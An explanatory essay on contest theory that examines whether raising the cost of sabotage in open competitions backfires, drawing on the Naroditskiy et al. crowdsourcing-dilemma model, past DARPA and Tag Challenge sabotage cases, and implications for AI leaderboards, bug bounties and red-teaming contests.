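# Does raising the cost of sabotage in open contests backfire? Contest theory and AI evaluation competitions

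## Open contests, sabotage and what an attack costs

Contest theory is the part of economics that studies competitions in which people try to win a prize by spending effort or money they cannot get back. In an architecture competition, for example, the losing firms never recover the hours they put into their drawings. Elections, patent races and most sports are contests too. A contestant can improve her chances by doing better work or by sabotage, which is the economists' term for making a rival's work worse. *Sabotage*, a textbook chapter by Beviá and Corchón (2024), takes examples from the workplace, political campaigns and the Luddites.

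Raising the cost of sabotage through fines, identity checks or better security could backfire. *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2014) models an open contest between two closely matched sides and finds that costlier attacks do not become rarer and that the weaker side wins more often, roughly because the higher cost also discourages the stronger side from retaliating. The finding has some practical relevance now that companies and researchers use open competitions to test AI systems, because the organisers have to decide how difficult to make attacks.

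### The terms

A contest is open when anyone may enter, often under a name that is nearly free to create, such as a new email address. Sabotage is a costly act that lowers a rival's result, or corrupts the judging, without improving the saboteur's own work. For example, scattering the pieces of a rival's half-finished jigsaw is sabotage, but finishing one's own faster is not. The stronger contestant is the one who would win if nobody attacked, and the other is the weaker.

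The attack cost, *q*, is what one attack costs the attacker as a share of the prize. If the prize is $50,000 and an attack takes $500 worth of time and risk, *q* is 0.01. Naroditskiy and colleagues include the labour of disrupting a rival, the trouble of setting up multiple identities, and any fine the attacker pays when caught. The damage, *d*, is how much of the victim's lead one successful attack removes, and the success probability, *s*, is the chance that an attack does this damage.

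An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. If everyone drives on the left, for example, no single driver gains by switching to the right. Some games have no equilibrium unless the players randomise. A footballer who always shoots penalties to the left will soon face goalkeepers who always dive left, so she mixes her shots. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, each side randomises at rates that leave the other indifferent between its options, so how often each player picks a side depends on what the other stands to gain.

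Comparative statics means changing one parameter and comparing the equilibrium before and after, such as how much petrol is sold before and after a tax rise. Here the parameter is usually *q*. A higher attack cost can backfire in three senses: the weaker contestant wins more often, more attacks go undetected, or the contestants' total payoffs fall. Any of these can happen without the others, so anyone who says a higher cost backfires has to specify which they mean.

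### Three contests that attracted saboteurs

Naroditskiy and colleagues had three real competitions in mind. Their co-author Manuel Cebrian, a computational social scientist, was on the targeted team in each, and much of the record comes from the people who were attacked.

On 5 December 2009 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, moored ten red weather balloons at undisclosed public sites across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to report all ten locations. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won this Network Challenge in under nine hours by promising shares of the prize to whoever found a balloon and to the chain of people who had recruited the finder. The team received more than 200 reported sightings, of which 30 to 40 were accurate, according to *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, a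 paper by members of the MIT team and a rival team.

Some of the false reports were deliberate. DARPA's official report on the event (2011) listed spoofing, viruses and doctored photographs among the problems teams faced. One picture showed a balloon over Brown University in Providence, where there was none; the MIT team worked out that somebody had altered an image from DARPA's website, according to Scientific American. A team needed every location to win, so a contestant who already knew a few had good reason to mislead the others. Norman Whitaker of DARPA called the hunt "a huge game theory simulation" in HeraldNet's *Balloon-finding contest explores online cooperation*. Other people seem to have had no such reason, and some told the MIT team afterwards that they "had fun spamming us" (Campus Technology, *MIT Takes Prize for Balloon-Based Experiment in Social Networking*, 2009).

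Naroditskiy and colleagues rate a fake sighting as costly, because it takes some skill in deception and people who pose in a fake picture risk being recognised. They rate the damage as low, since a false report leaves the true ones intact. The damage rating looks right, because MIT lost time to checking but still won. The cost rating probably holds only for the best forgeries. More than 160 of the reports MIT received were wrong, and even if many were honest mistakes, the ordinary hoax can't have taken much effort. The runner-up, a team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute that found nine balloons, had promised its winnings to charity and believed that this discouraged hoaxers. Such a promise would reduce the motive for an attack without making one harder. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020), a ten-year retrospective, treats misinformation as an essential feature of such contests.

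Sabotage badly hurt one team in DARPA's Shredder Challenge, which began on 27 October 2011. The agency offered $50,000 to the first team to reconstruct five shredded documents and solve the puzzles in them. Almost 9,000 teams registered, and the documents had been shredded into more than 10,000 pieces, according to *Shredder Challenge solved* (2011). A team at the University of California, San Diego, started two weeks late and used a shared online board where any visitor could move any piece. More than 3,600 people joined, and within four days they had rebuilt three documents and reached second place. DARPA updated its public ranking on 20 November. "That's when the attacks started," Cebrian said in the account UC San Diego published a month later. That night and on the following nights, somebody pulled apart what the volunteers had assembled.

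The team logged every move. Over 38 hours, 342 users had made 39,299 moves on the fourth puzzle before the first attack. One user undid that work in 416 moves and less than an hour. The attack looked to the team like the work of a group, and Cebrian spoke of "at least three or four people" in an interview with Federal News Network at the time. The journalist Mark Harris reports in *How A Lone Hacker Shredded the Myth of Crowdsourcing* that a data scientist, Nicolas Stefanovitch, later used the logs to trace almost all the destruction to two people. Harris then found the main one, a software engineer he calls Adam, who had entered the contest with a friend and ranked somewhere in the top 50.

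Adam's attacks lasted a couple of hours in total. At $100 an hour for his time and his helper's, the whole campaign cost about $400, less than one per cent of the prize, and the rules contained no penalty for interfering with another team. San Diego could restore the board from saved copies, but the loss of volunteers did lasting harm. Harris reports that hundreds left, no productive newcomer arrived after the attacks, and the remaining crowd was about two-thirds as efficient as before and took nearly ten times as long to recover from setbacks. The team finished sixth. Cebrian was "fully confident" that it would otherwise have solved everything within a week, but nobody can check that, and the winner was a strong team that put nearly 600 hours into the task.

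Two details of this case do not fit well with the theory it helped to inspire. In the 2014 model, a contestant attacks because the attack may win him the prize, but Adam told Harris that he had not really expected to win and that he did it "for the lulz". For someone who enjoys the attack, part of its cost is a benefit, and a modest rise in that cost may not affect him at all.

UC San Diego defended itself by banning accounts, requiring registration, slowing the rate at which users could move pieces, and finally restricting the last puzzle to a subset of its twenty best performers. These measures made both attacking and helping harder, and UC San Diego acknowledged that its new reputation system limited what newcomers could do. This harm from raising the attack cost differs from the one in the model, where a higher *q* affects only people who attack.

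The third competition, the Tag Challenge of 31 March 2012, was smaller. The US State Department sponsored it, and the prize was $5,000. Teams had twelve hours to find and photograph five people in Washington, New York, London, Stockholm and Bratislava. They worked from one mug shot of each person, released that morning (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2013, *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt*). Cebrian's team, CrowdScanner, found three of the five, and its nearest competitor found one (Patringenaru and Al Zarei, 2012, *Global manhunt pushes limits of social mobilization*).

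Here the saboteurs attacked reputation. A passer-by who photographed a target would send the picture to a team she had heard of, trusted to pay her, and expected to win. In *Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization*, the winners' own report, Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues say that a rival called Tag Team posted messages disparaging CrowdScanner's competence and urging people not to support it. Tag Team's follower count also rose from 37 to more than 12,000 overnight, apparently because it had bought followers. Another account used a name almost identical to the organisers', and an unknown sender submitted files that CrowdScanner suspected were malicious.

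Nobody recorded how much money or effort any of this took, but posting hostile messages takes about as little as any form of sabotage. The messages don't seem to have achieved much. CrowdScanner won, and Rahwan and colleagues believe that the flood of messages mostly hurt Tag Team's own credibility. The bought followers are a borderline case under the definition above. They took nothing directly from a rival, but they distorted the evidence volunteers used to judge the teams and didn't make Tag Team any better at finding people.

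In two of the three contests, the team under attack won anyway. The episodes are good evidence that open contests attract sabotage, but much weaker evidence that sabotage decides them. They also don't show what a higher attack cost does, because nobody ran the same contest at two different attack costs. And they come from a particular kind of crowdsourcing. When the 2014 paper appeared, Joseph Davis, an information systems professor at the University of Sydney, told The Conversation that it applied to "only a small subset", namely adversarial contests. Lubna Alam of the University of Canberra pointed to the Australian national library's newspaper digitisation project, which she said had run for more than five years without a case of vandalism. Both comments fit the definitions. If there is no prize that only one side can win, people gain nothing by spoiling someone else's work, and the only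 remaining threat is from people like Adam, who do it for amusement.

### Three things an attacker can aim at

Three kinds of open competition now help test AI systems. On a public-vote leaderboard, visitors compare answers from different AI models and vote for the better one, and the organiser uses the votes to rank the models. The contestants are the models' developers, and their prize is the rank and the publicity it brings. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. A red-teaming contest pays people to make an AI system misbehave so its developer can fix the fault.

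People use the word "attack" in all three settings for acts with quite different consequences. An attacker may target a rival contestant, as Adam did. He may target the judging process, for instance by casting votes in bad faith to push a favoured model up the table. Or he may target the AI system under test by trying to get it to do something its developer has forbidden. Damaging a rival or corrupting the judging is sabotage. Breaking the AI system, within the rules of a red-teaming contest, is the work the organiser has offered to pay for, and a contestant who does it well legitimately improves her own result. She would be a saboteur if she tricked the scoring system into recording a success she never had.

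The older contests mostly involved attacks on rivals, probably in part because their judging was hard to corrupt. DARPA knew where its balloons were. The Tag Challenge organisers had printed a secret code on each target's shirt, so a photograph of the wrong person was worthless. The organiser of a public-vote leaderboard has no such answer to check against. It wants to know which model people prefer, and the votes are its only evidence. Because anyone can vote, someone who can create accounts cheaply can control a large share of the votes. A bug bounty lies in between, because the organiser can usually test whether a reported flaw is real but must spend staff time doing so, much as the MIT team spent its afternoon separating real balloon sightings from false ones.

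Whether making attacks harder or more expensive helps the organiser also depends on the target. An identity check on voters makes a leaderboard harder to corrupt, and the organiser hopes it will reduce bad votes. But the organiser of a red-teaming contest wants people to attack the AI system, so charging for each attempt, for example, discourages the attacks the contest was set up to collect.

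## The two-player model in which costlier attacks help the weaker side

Naroditskiy and colleagues reduce an open contest to two contestants, one prize and two decisions. The contestant with the better solution at the end takes the whole prize. The prize's value is set to 1, so a payoff of 0.4 means 40 per cent of the prize.

In the first stage, each contestant decides whether to work in-house or in the open, which means inviting a crowd to help. Open work is likely to be better, but nobody can know how much better until the crowd has turned up. Naroditskiy and colleagues represent quality by a single number, which they call productivity. In-house work always has a productivity of 0, while open work has a productivity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If nobody attacks, the contestant with the higher productivity wins, and two in-house contestants have an even chance each.

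Both contestants can also see how productive an open project has turned out to be, and a rival can attack it, whereas in-house work is safe from attack. This visibility fits two of the contests that inspired the model. In the Shredder Challenge, each team's progress was public, and in the Tag Challenge, teams announced how many targets they had found because this attracted helpers.

In the second stage, each contestant decides whether to attack without knowing what the other will do. An attack costs the attacker *q* and lowers the victim's productivity by *d*. Both contestants know *q* and *d*, which lie between 0 and 1. Each can attack at most once, and in the basic version every attack succeeds.

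A contestant choosing between open and in-house work has to anticipate the attacks that may follow, so solving the model means starting with the second stage and working back.

### Two rivals within reach of each other

Suppose both contestants have worked in the open, their productivities are 0.9 and 0.3, and an attack lowers the rival's productivity by 0.4. The weaker contestant can't catch up even by attacking, so he doesn't attack. The stronger contestant therefore has nothing to fear, and she wins without either of them spending anything.

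Now suppose the stronger player's productivity is 0.7 and the weaker player's is 0.5. If only the weaker player attacks, the stronger player drops to 0.3 and falls behind. If both attack, the weaker player also drops, to 0.1, and the stronger player leads by 0.2, just as she did before the attacks, but both players have borne the cost of attacking.

The payoffs are the same for any gap between the rivals smaller than *d*. In each cell below, the stronger side's payoff comes first.

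| | Weaker side attacks | Weaker side does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side attacks** | 1 − *q*, −*q* | 1 − *q*, 0 |
| **Stronger side does not attack** | 0, 1 − *q* | 1, 0 |

None of the four cells is stable. If neither side attacks, the weaker side would do better to attack, because he would get 1 − *q* instead of nothing. If only he attacks, the stronger side loses the prize, which she could have kept by spending *q* on an attack of her own. If both attack, he spends *q* and still loses, so he would do better to stop. If only she attacks, she spends *q* on protection she doesn't need, so she would do better to stop too, which leads back to the first case.

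The equilibrium is therefore mixed, as with the penalty taker and the goalkeeper. Each side has to attack at a rate that leaves the other indifferent, and this condition determines both rates.

Let *w* be the probability that the weaker side attacks, and *p* the probability that the stronger side does. If the stronger side attacks, it keeps the prize whatever the weaker side does, and ends up with 1 − *q*. If it doesn't attack, it keeps the prize only when the weaker side doesn't attack either, so its average payoff is 1 − *w*. The two payoffs are equal when *w* = *q*.

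The weaker side gets 0 if he doesn't attack. If he does, he pays *q* and wins the prize only when she has not attacked, so attacking is worth (1 − *p*) − *q* on average. This equals 0 when *p* = 1 − *q*.

In the game's only equilibrium, the weaker side therefore attacks with probability *q* and the stronger side with probability 1 − *q*. Raising the cost of attacking increases *q*, so the weaker side attacks more often and the stronger side less often.

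The stronger side's attack works like insurance. She is already winning, so her only reason to attack her rival is that he might attack her. Attacking costs her *q* and makes the prize safe, which is worthwhile only if the probability that he attacks is at least *q*. If he attacked less often than that, she would stop attacking, and he would then want to attack every time. If he attacked more often, she would always attack, and his attacks would be wasted. His attack rate can therefore only settle at *q*. When *q* rises, she tolerates a larger risk before she attacks, so he can attack more often.

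Each side's attack rate thus depends on the other side's cost of attacking. This is a general property of mixed-strategy equilibria, and Rasmusen (1996), in *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies*, illustrates it with a stylised tennis match. The server chooses which side to serve to, and the receiver chooses which side to prepare for. Rasmusen raises the receiver's reward for correctly expecting a serve to the forehand from 9 to 90. The receiver still prepares for that serve 40 per cent of the time, but solving the game shows that the server cuts his serves to the forehand from 40 per cent to about 6 per cent.

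Theorists have long known about such effects. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, noticed that in small games where one player's gain is the other's loss, raising the payoff from a combination of choices makes both players less likely to choose it. *Comparative statics of mixed-strategy equilibria in noncooperative two-person games* (1984) extends their observation to games with more options.

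This kind of result can reasonably be ignored in some games because the players would probably settle on a different equilibrium. In an exercise in the textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, two people can complete a task only if both make an effort, which costs each of them *c*. In the mixed equilibrium, each makes the effort with probability *c*, so a higher cost makes them more likely to work. But the game has two other equilibria, in which both work or neither does, and two people who know each other would probably settle on one of those. The contest has no such alternative when the rivals are within reach of each other, so anyone who rejects the 2014 result has to dispute the payoffs or doubt that people play the equilibrium.

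### What changes when the cost rises

Suppose an organiser raises the cost of an attack from 0.2 to 0.6 of the prize. With a $50,000 prize, the cost rises from $10,000 to $30,000. For two open rivals within reach of each other, the equilibrium changes as follows.

| | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker side attacks | 20% | 60% |
| Stronger side attacks | 80% | 40% |
| Expected number of attacks | 1 | 1 |
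| Nobody attacks | 16% | 24% |
| Weaker side wins | 4% | 36% |
| Total payoff | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The weaker side wins only if it attacks and the stronger side doesn't. This happens with probability *q* × *q*, or *q*². Tripling the cost triples *q*, so the weaker side becomes nine times as likely to win.

The expected number of attacks is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 at any cost, so raising the cost changes who attacks but not the average number of attacks. The share of contests with no attacks can still change, because a contest can have zero, one or two. That share is *q*(1 − *q*), which rises from 16 to 24 per cent in this example but never exceeds 25 per cent. An organiser who wanted only more contests without attacks would have gained a little here, but many more contests would have had the wrong winner.

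Total payoff falls because the two sides still make one attack on average between them, and each attack now costs more. The prize is worth 1 and is always awarded, so their combined payoff is 1 − *q*, all of which goes to the stronger side. A higher cost helps the weaker side win more often, but its spending on attacks cancels out its winnings. When the cost is 0.6, for example, it wins 36 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.36, and attacks in 60 per cent of contests, which also costs it 0.36 on average.

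So the higher cost backfires in two of the three senses distinguished earlier, because the weaker contestant wins more often and total payoffs fall. The model has no audits, and any fine for getting caught is part of *q*, so the model can't be used to tell whether more attacks go undetected.

Naroditskiy and colleagues also conclude that a higher cost of attacking lowers social welfare. They deliberately don't define social welfare exactly, but they assume it increases with the quality of the winning solution and with total payoffs, both of which fall as *q* rises. They find that free attacks would be best for society, because the stronger side would always attack, the weaker side would gain nothing by attacking, and the better solution would always win at no cost.

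I would be a mistake to read this as advice to make sabotage free.

With free attacks, the stronger side would damage her rival's project in every close contest. The payoffs don't include the value of the destroyed work, so they omit any loss to the organiser or to the volunteers who built the project. The weaker side's restraint is also fragile, because he loses nothing by making a futile attack when attacks are free.

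At the other extreme, as the cost approaches the value of the prize, the weaker side almost always attacks and almost always wins, and the total payoff is close to zero. A cost above the prize would end the attacks, since attacking would cost more than winning is worth, but *q* stays below 1 in the basic model.

These results describe where behaviour settles, which may differ from what happens just after the cost rises. Suppose the cost rises to 0.6 while the weaker side is still attacking 20 per cent of the time and the stronger side 80 per cent. An attack would then cost the stronger side 0.6 to protect against a 20 per cent risk, and it would cost the weaker side 0.6 for a 20 per cent chance of the prize. Both would do better to stop, and the organiser might well conclude that the measure had worked. The weaker side has a reason to start again only once he realises that the stronger side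 has stopped, and in a one-off contest between strangers he may never realise it.

### Choosing between open and in-house work

In the first stage the contestants don't yet know how productive their crowds will be, so they have to average over all the possibilities. These form a square, with one contestant's productivity along the bottom and the other's up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Every point in the square is equally likely. The points where one contestant leads by more than *d* form two triangles in opposite corners, one for each leader, and each has an area of (1 − *d*)²/2. The band between them, where the gap is at most *d*, has an area of 2*d* − *d*², which is the probability that two open contestants end up within reach of each other. It is 19 per cent if *d* is 0.1, and 84 per cent if *d* is 0.6.

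Naroditskiy and colleagues state that their figure of one expected attack applies to rivals who are this close, but later accounts often omit that condition. *Research finds crowdsourcing is vulnerable to malicious behaviour*, a 2014 University of Southampton news release, described higher costs as "not an effective way of deterring" attacks without giving the condition. Naroditskiy told The Conversation that companies should treat malicious behaviour as a cost of crowdsourcing, since it was the norm. In *Rating Protocol Design for Extortion and Cooperation in the Crowdsourcing Contest Dilemma*, Lu, Xin and colleagues (2017) write that the expected number of attacks is one whatever the parameters. Over all contests between two open contestants, it is actually 2*d* − *d*². If one attack can remove only a tenth of the possible productivity, about four contests in five have no attack at all.

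The same areas give the payoff a contestant can expect if both work in the open. With probability (1 − *d*)²/2 she leads by more than *d* and receives 1. With probability *d* − *d*²/2 she leads by less than *d* and receives 1 − *q* on average. If she is behind, she receives 0. Together these come to

½ − (*d* − *d*²/2)*q*.

With *d* at 0.6, raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts each contestant's expected payoff from about 0.42 to 0.25. If both could promise not to attack, each would expect 0.5. Naroditskiy and colleagues compare this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison works only before the productivities are known, because a weaker side that knows it is behind gets nothing from a truce.

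If only one contestant works in the open, the other has a productivity of 0 and can win only by attacking. He attacks whenever the open project's productivity is below *d*, which happens with probability *d*, and at any cost below the prize, because 1 − *q* is better than nothing. His expected payoff is *d*(1 − *q*), and the open contestant's is 1 − *d*. She can't strike back at in-house work, so a higher cost doesn't help him by discouraging retaliation, and his chance of winning stays at *d*. The attack on the San Diego team looks more like this case than like a fight between two open projects, since the main attacker had entered with just one friend.

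The full set of expected payoffs for the first stage is below, with the first contestant's payoff first.

| | Second contestant open | Second contestant in-house |
|---|---|---|
| **First contestant open** | ½ − (*d* − *d*²/2)*q* for each | 1 − *d*, *d*(1 − *q*) |
| **First contestant in-house** | *d*(1 − *q*), 1 − *d* | ½, ½ |

If both players are working in-house, either one gains by switching to open work when 1 − *d* is more than ½, or *d* is below ½. With damage that low, open work is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both choose it regardless of the attack cost. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would get a higher payoff if both stayed in-house. The outcome suits an organiser who wants good solutions, since the better of two open projects has an average productivity of two-thirds before any attacks, compared with 0 for in-house work.

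When *d* is ½ or more, both working in-house is an equilibrium. Both working in the open is also an equilibrium, but only if neither would rather retreat in-house and attack from there. This requires

½ − (*d* − *d*²/2)*q* ≥ *d*(1 − *q*),

which simplifies to *q* ≥ (2*d* − 1)/*d*². If *d* is 0.6, the attack cost has to be at least 0.56. If *d* is 0.8, it has to be at least 0.94.

A higher cost of attacking can therefore keep a contest open, because it hurts an in-house attacker more than an open contestant. The in-house attacker bears that cost every time he wins, while an open contestant sometimes wins without attacking. In the example above, with *d* at 0.6, nobody would work in the open at a cost of 0.2, but both might at 0.6. The same increase raises the weaker side's share of close contests from 4 to 36 per cent, which an organiser who needs the crowd might reasonably accept in exchange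 for an open contest.

This is only a possibility, because working in-house remains an equilibrium at the higher cost. The contestants prefer that equilibrium, since each expects 0.5 in-house and about 0.25 in the open. The model does not determine which of the two equilibria they reach.

Naroditskiy and colleagues therefore advise organisers to limit the damage an attack can do instead of raising the cost of attacks. If damage is below ½, contestants choose open work at any attack cost. Above ½, even a high attack cost makes open work possible but doesn't guarantee it. Lower damage also means that fewer rivals are close enough for an attack to change who wins. At an attack cost of 0.6, cutting the damage *d* from 0.6 to 0.1 reduces the weaker side's overall chance of winning from 30 per cent to 7 per cent. Saving copies of a puzzle limits damage, while compulsory registration mainly raises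 the attack cost.

The advice seems sound, except that lowering the damage *d* does not reduce attacks while the contest is still close. The attack rates there are *q* and 1 − *q*, neither of which depends on *d*.

### The limits the authors acknowledge

Naroditskiy and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on simplifying assumptions and that each new application would need to be checked separately. They assume two contestants who know each other's productivity exactly, who care only about average payoffs, not risk, and whose productivities are equally likely to take any value. They also extend the model to attacks that may fail, and find the same pattern over part of the range of costs.

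The model is also limited because it counts only relative performance. A brilliant solution and a poor one earn the same prize if they come first, which is why the contestants' payoffs are highest when nobody uses a crowd. The authors suggest adding a minimum quality standard and a cost of effort. They also suggest tying the winner's reward to the combined progress of all the teams, so that a contestant who destroyed a rival's work would shrink her own prize.

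For contests with many entrants, they think the model is still informative about the top two. In *Crowdsourcing Dilemma*, an earlier version of the paper, Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues (2013) also guessed that extra contestants would hurt the leader even more, because several rivals might attack her at once. Contestants in the middle of the field, rather than the weakest, would then benefit. The journal version drops this guess and leaves the question open.

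The authors hoped that contestants who met repeatedly might learn to leave each other alone. Oishi, Cebrian and colleagues (2014) tested this idea mathematically in *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game*. They examined all 4,096 strategies in which a player reacts to the opponent's previous move and found 16 that were stable for some values of *d* and *q*. Repetition raised payoffs only when the damage and the cost were both small. In their version, unlike the original, players decide whether to attack before anyone's productivity is known. With that change, not attacking becomes stable when the cost is high, so a high cost deters attacks as it ordinarily would.

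Lu and colleagues propose that the organiser keep a rating for each contestant. Those who work in the open and don't attack earn or keep a good rating, and those with a bad rating receive less for their work. An attacker then risks losing future income on top of bearing the immediate cost of the attack. The scheme requires contestants to keep the same name from one contest to the next, which open entry does not guarantee.

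Naroditskiy and colleagues called for a laboratory or field experiment to test whether costlier attacks lead the weaker side to attack more and win more often. The paper contains no data on how people behave when the cost changes.

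## Which assumptions the result needs

We can test how much the 2014 result depends on the model's assumptions by changing them one at a time, even without data on how people respond to a higher attack cost. The claim that the weaker side wins more often holds under more of these changes than the claim that attacks do not become rarer.

### Attacks that can fail

In the basic model, every attack succeeds. Naroditskiy and colleagues also analyse attacks that succeed with probability *s* and otherwise do nothing, though an attack costs *q* either way. If both sides attack, the weaker side now has some chance of winning, because its attack may work while the stronger side's fails, which happens with probability *s*(1 − *s*).

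If she doesn't attack, attacking is worth *s* to him on average, so he never attacks when *q* is above *s*. She attacks only to protect herself. If he is certain to attack, her chance of losing is *s* if she does nothing and *s*(1 − *s*) if she also attacks. Attacking therefore saves her *s*² of the prize on average, so she never attacks when *q* is above *s*².

There are four regions. When *q* is above *s*, neither side attacks. When *q* is between *s*² and *s*, only the weaker side attacks, and he always does. When *q* is below *s*², the stronger side would attack if she were certain that he would, so the outcome depends on whether he would still attack knowing that she would too. If *q* is also below *s*(1 − *s*), he would, and both sides always attack. If *q* is between *s*(1 − *s*) and *s*², both sides randomise, as in the basic model. He attacks with probability *q*/*s*² and she attacks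 with probability (*s* − *q*)/*s*².

If attacks succeed 60 per cent of the time, the boundaries are at costs of 0.24, 0.36 and 0.6. The results below use one cost from each region.

| | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker side attacks | 100% | 83% | 100% | 0% |
| Stronger side attacks | 100% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected number of attacks | 2 | 1.67 | 1 | 0 |
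| Weaker side wins | 24% | 25% | 60% | 0% |
| Total payoff | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A higher cost makes attacks rarer here, but until the cost passes 0.6 of the prize, most of the attacks that disappear are the stronger side's. With a $50,000 prize, raising the cost of an attack from $15,000 to $25,000 reduces the number of attacks but more than doubles the weaker side's chance of winning. Attacks stop only when the cost exceeds what an unanswered attack is worth on average, which is $30,000 in this example, so a cost of $35,000 ends them. An increase to just below $30,000 produces the worst contest.

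The weaker contestant's chance of winning doesn't always rise with the cost of sabotage. Just above a cost of 0.24, he no longer finds it worthwhile to attack every time, and his chance drops from 24 to 16 per cent before rising again. Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.25 would therefore help the better contestant slightly, although total payoff would still fall from 0.8 to 0.58.

Making attacks less reliable has a similar effect to making them more expensive. Naroditskiy and colleagues find that in the region where both sides randomise, the expected number of attacks is 1/*s*, where *s* is the probability that an attack works, so attacks become more frequent as they fail more often. If an attack costs 0.3, the weaker side wins 9 per cent of the time when attacks always work, 25 per cent when they work 60 per cent of the time and 50 per cent when they work half the time. But once *s* falls below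 0.3, the weaker side stops attacking. Better security can therefore deter attacks even when the cost of attacking is moderate, provided it makes them fail often enough.

In a further variation, *s* is 1 when the rivals are level and falls steadily to 0 as the gap between them approaches *d*. Naroditskiy and colleagues take this as a sign that their main results are robust, which seems too generous. An organiser usually has to set the attack cost before knowing how close the contest will be, so the relevant measure is the average over all possible gaps. If every gap up to *d* is equally likely, which is roughly true when *d* is small, their formulas imply the following shares of close contests won by the weaker side.

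| Attack cost | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks always succeed | 1% | 9% | 25% | 49% | 81% |
| Success depends on the gap | 17% | 18% | 23% | 20% | 9% |

In the second row, the weaker side's chance hardly changes over much of the range and then falls. A higher cost still helps a weaker side that is only just behind, but it deters one so far behind that an attack would probably fail, and these effects roughly cancel. The steep rise in the original result therefore depends on attacks being reliable even when the gap is nearly too large to close.

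### Different costs for the two sides

Naroditskiy and colleagues assume both contestants have the same attack cost. In practice the costs can easily differ, since a team with skilled programmers may need less effort to attack, and a well-known company may have more to lose if caught.

Let *q*₁ be the stronger side's cost of attacking and *q*₂ the weaker side's, and suppose again that attacks always succeed. The stronger side is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when the weaker side attacks with probability *q*₁. The weaker side is indifferent when the stronger side attacks with probability 1 − *q*₂. The weaker side wins when it attacks and the stronger side doesn't, which happens with probability *q*₁ × *q*₂. The total payoff is 1 − *q*₁.

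This separates two effects that the single *q* had combined.

| | *q*₁ = 0.2, *q*₂ = 0.2 | *q*₁ = 0.2, *q*₂ = 0.6 | *q*₁ = 0.6, *q*₂ = 0.6 | *q*₁ = 0.05, *q*₂ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker side attacks | 20% | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Stronger side attacks | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Weaker side wins | 4% | 12% | 36% | 3% |
| Total payoff | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.95 |

Raising only the weaker side's cost (first column to second) doesn't change how often he attacks, but it makes the stronger side less careful, so more of his attacks win him the prize. Total payoff stays the same because she saves on protection exactly what she loses in prizes. Raising her cost as well makes him attack three times as often and halves the total payoff. The original result therefore has two sources, and the fall in payoffs comes entirely from the stronger side's higher cost of responding.

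Lowering the stronger side's cost of protection helps in every respect. In the last column, the weaker side's cost of attacking is the same as in the third, but the stronger side's cost of responding is 0.05 instead of 0.6. The weaker side then attacks 5 per cent of the time and wins 3 per cent of the time.

Naroditskiy and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies if a contestant can respond by spending *q* on improving her own solution by *d* instead of damaging her rival's. A backup that lets a team restore its work has much the same effect. If the organiser provides backups to everyone, *q*₁ falls but *q*₂ need not. If the organiser makes everyone pass an identity check before changing anything, both may rise, because the victim's helpers must also pass it before repairing the damage.

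### An organiser who audits

In the contest so far, the person who might respond to an attack is a rival, but often it is an organiser, who can audit the results for tampering. Political scientists and economists have studied the case with an organiser for decades as the inspection game, usually with criminals and police officers as the players.

The older approach, which dates from the economist Gary Becker's work in 1968, assumes that the authorities can set the chance of getting caught. A would-be offender compares the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by that chance. *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption* (Spengler 2014) summarises Becker's advice as setting high penalties and inspecting rarely, because fines bring in money and inspectors have to be paid.

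Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, objected that police officers also respond to incentives. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. A driver deciding whether to speed faces officers who may stop patrolling if nobody speeds. The Robinson Crusoe fallacy is Tsebelis's name for treating such an opponent like the weather. He concluded that in equilibrium a larger penalty reduces how often the police enforce the law but not how often people break it.

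Rauhut and Junker (2009) set out the algebra in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. A crime brings the offender a gain *g*, but he also suffers a larger punishment *p* if an inspector catches him. An inspection costs the inspector *k* and brings a reward *r* if it uncovers a crime. The inspector is indifferent when the crime rate is *k*/*r*, and the offender is indifferent when the inspection rate is *g*/*p*. The punishment appears only in the inspection rate. As in the contest, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs.

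In this example, the offender is someone who might tamper with a contest, and the inspector is its organiser. An undetected attack is worth $10,000 to the attacker. An audit costs 5 per cent of the harm that a missed attack would do. It always finds an attack and prevents both the harm and the attacker's gain, but the attacker has already paid for the attack.

The organiser is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when 5 per cent of contests contain an attack. It would always audit if attacks were more common and never audit if they were rarer. An attacker who pays $1,000 per attack is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when the chance of escaping an audit is 10 per cent, since a 10 per cent chance of gaining $10,000 is worth $1,000 on average. If the attack costs $4,000, the chance of escaping has to be 40 per cent.

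| | Attack costs $1,000 | Attack costs $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Contests with an attack | 5% | 5% |
| Contests audited | 90% | 60% |
| Contests with an undetected attack | 0.5% | 2% |

More attacks go undetected, which is the remaining sense of backfire and one the two-player contest couldn't capture. The organiser's finances don't suffer, because it saves on audits what it loses through missed attacks. Together, audits and missed attacks cost it 5 per cent of the harm per contest on average in both columns. People who rely on the results lose if the organiser hasn't counted the harm to them as its own.

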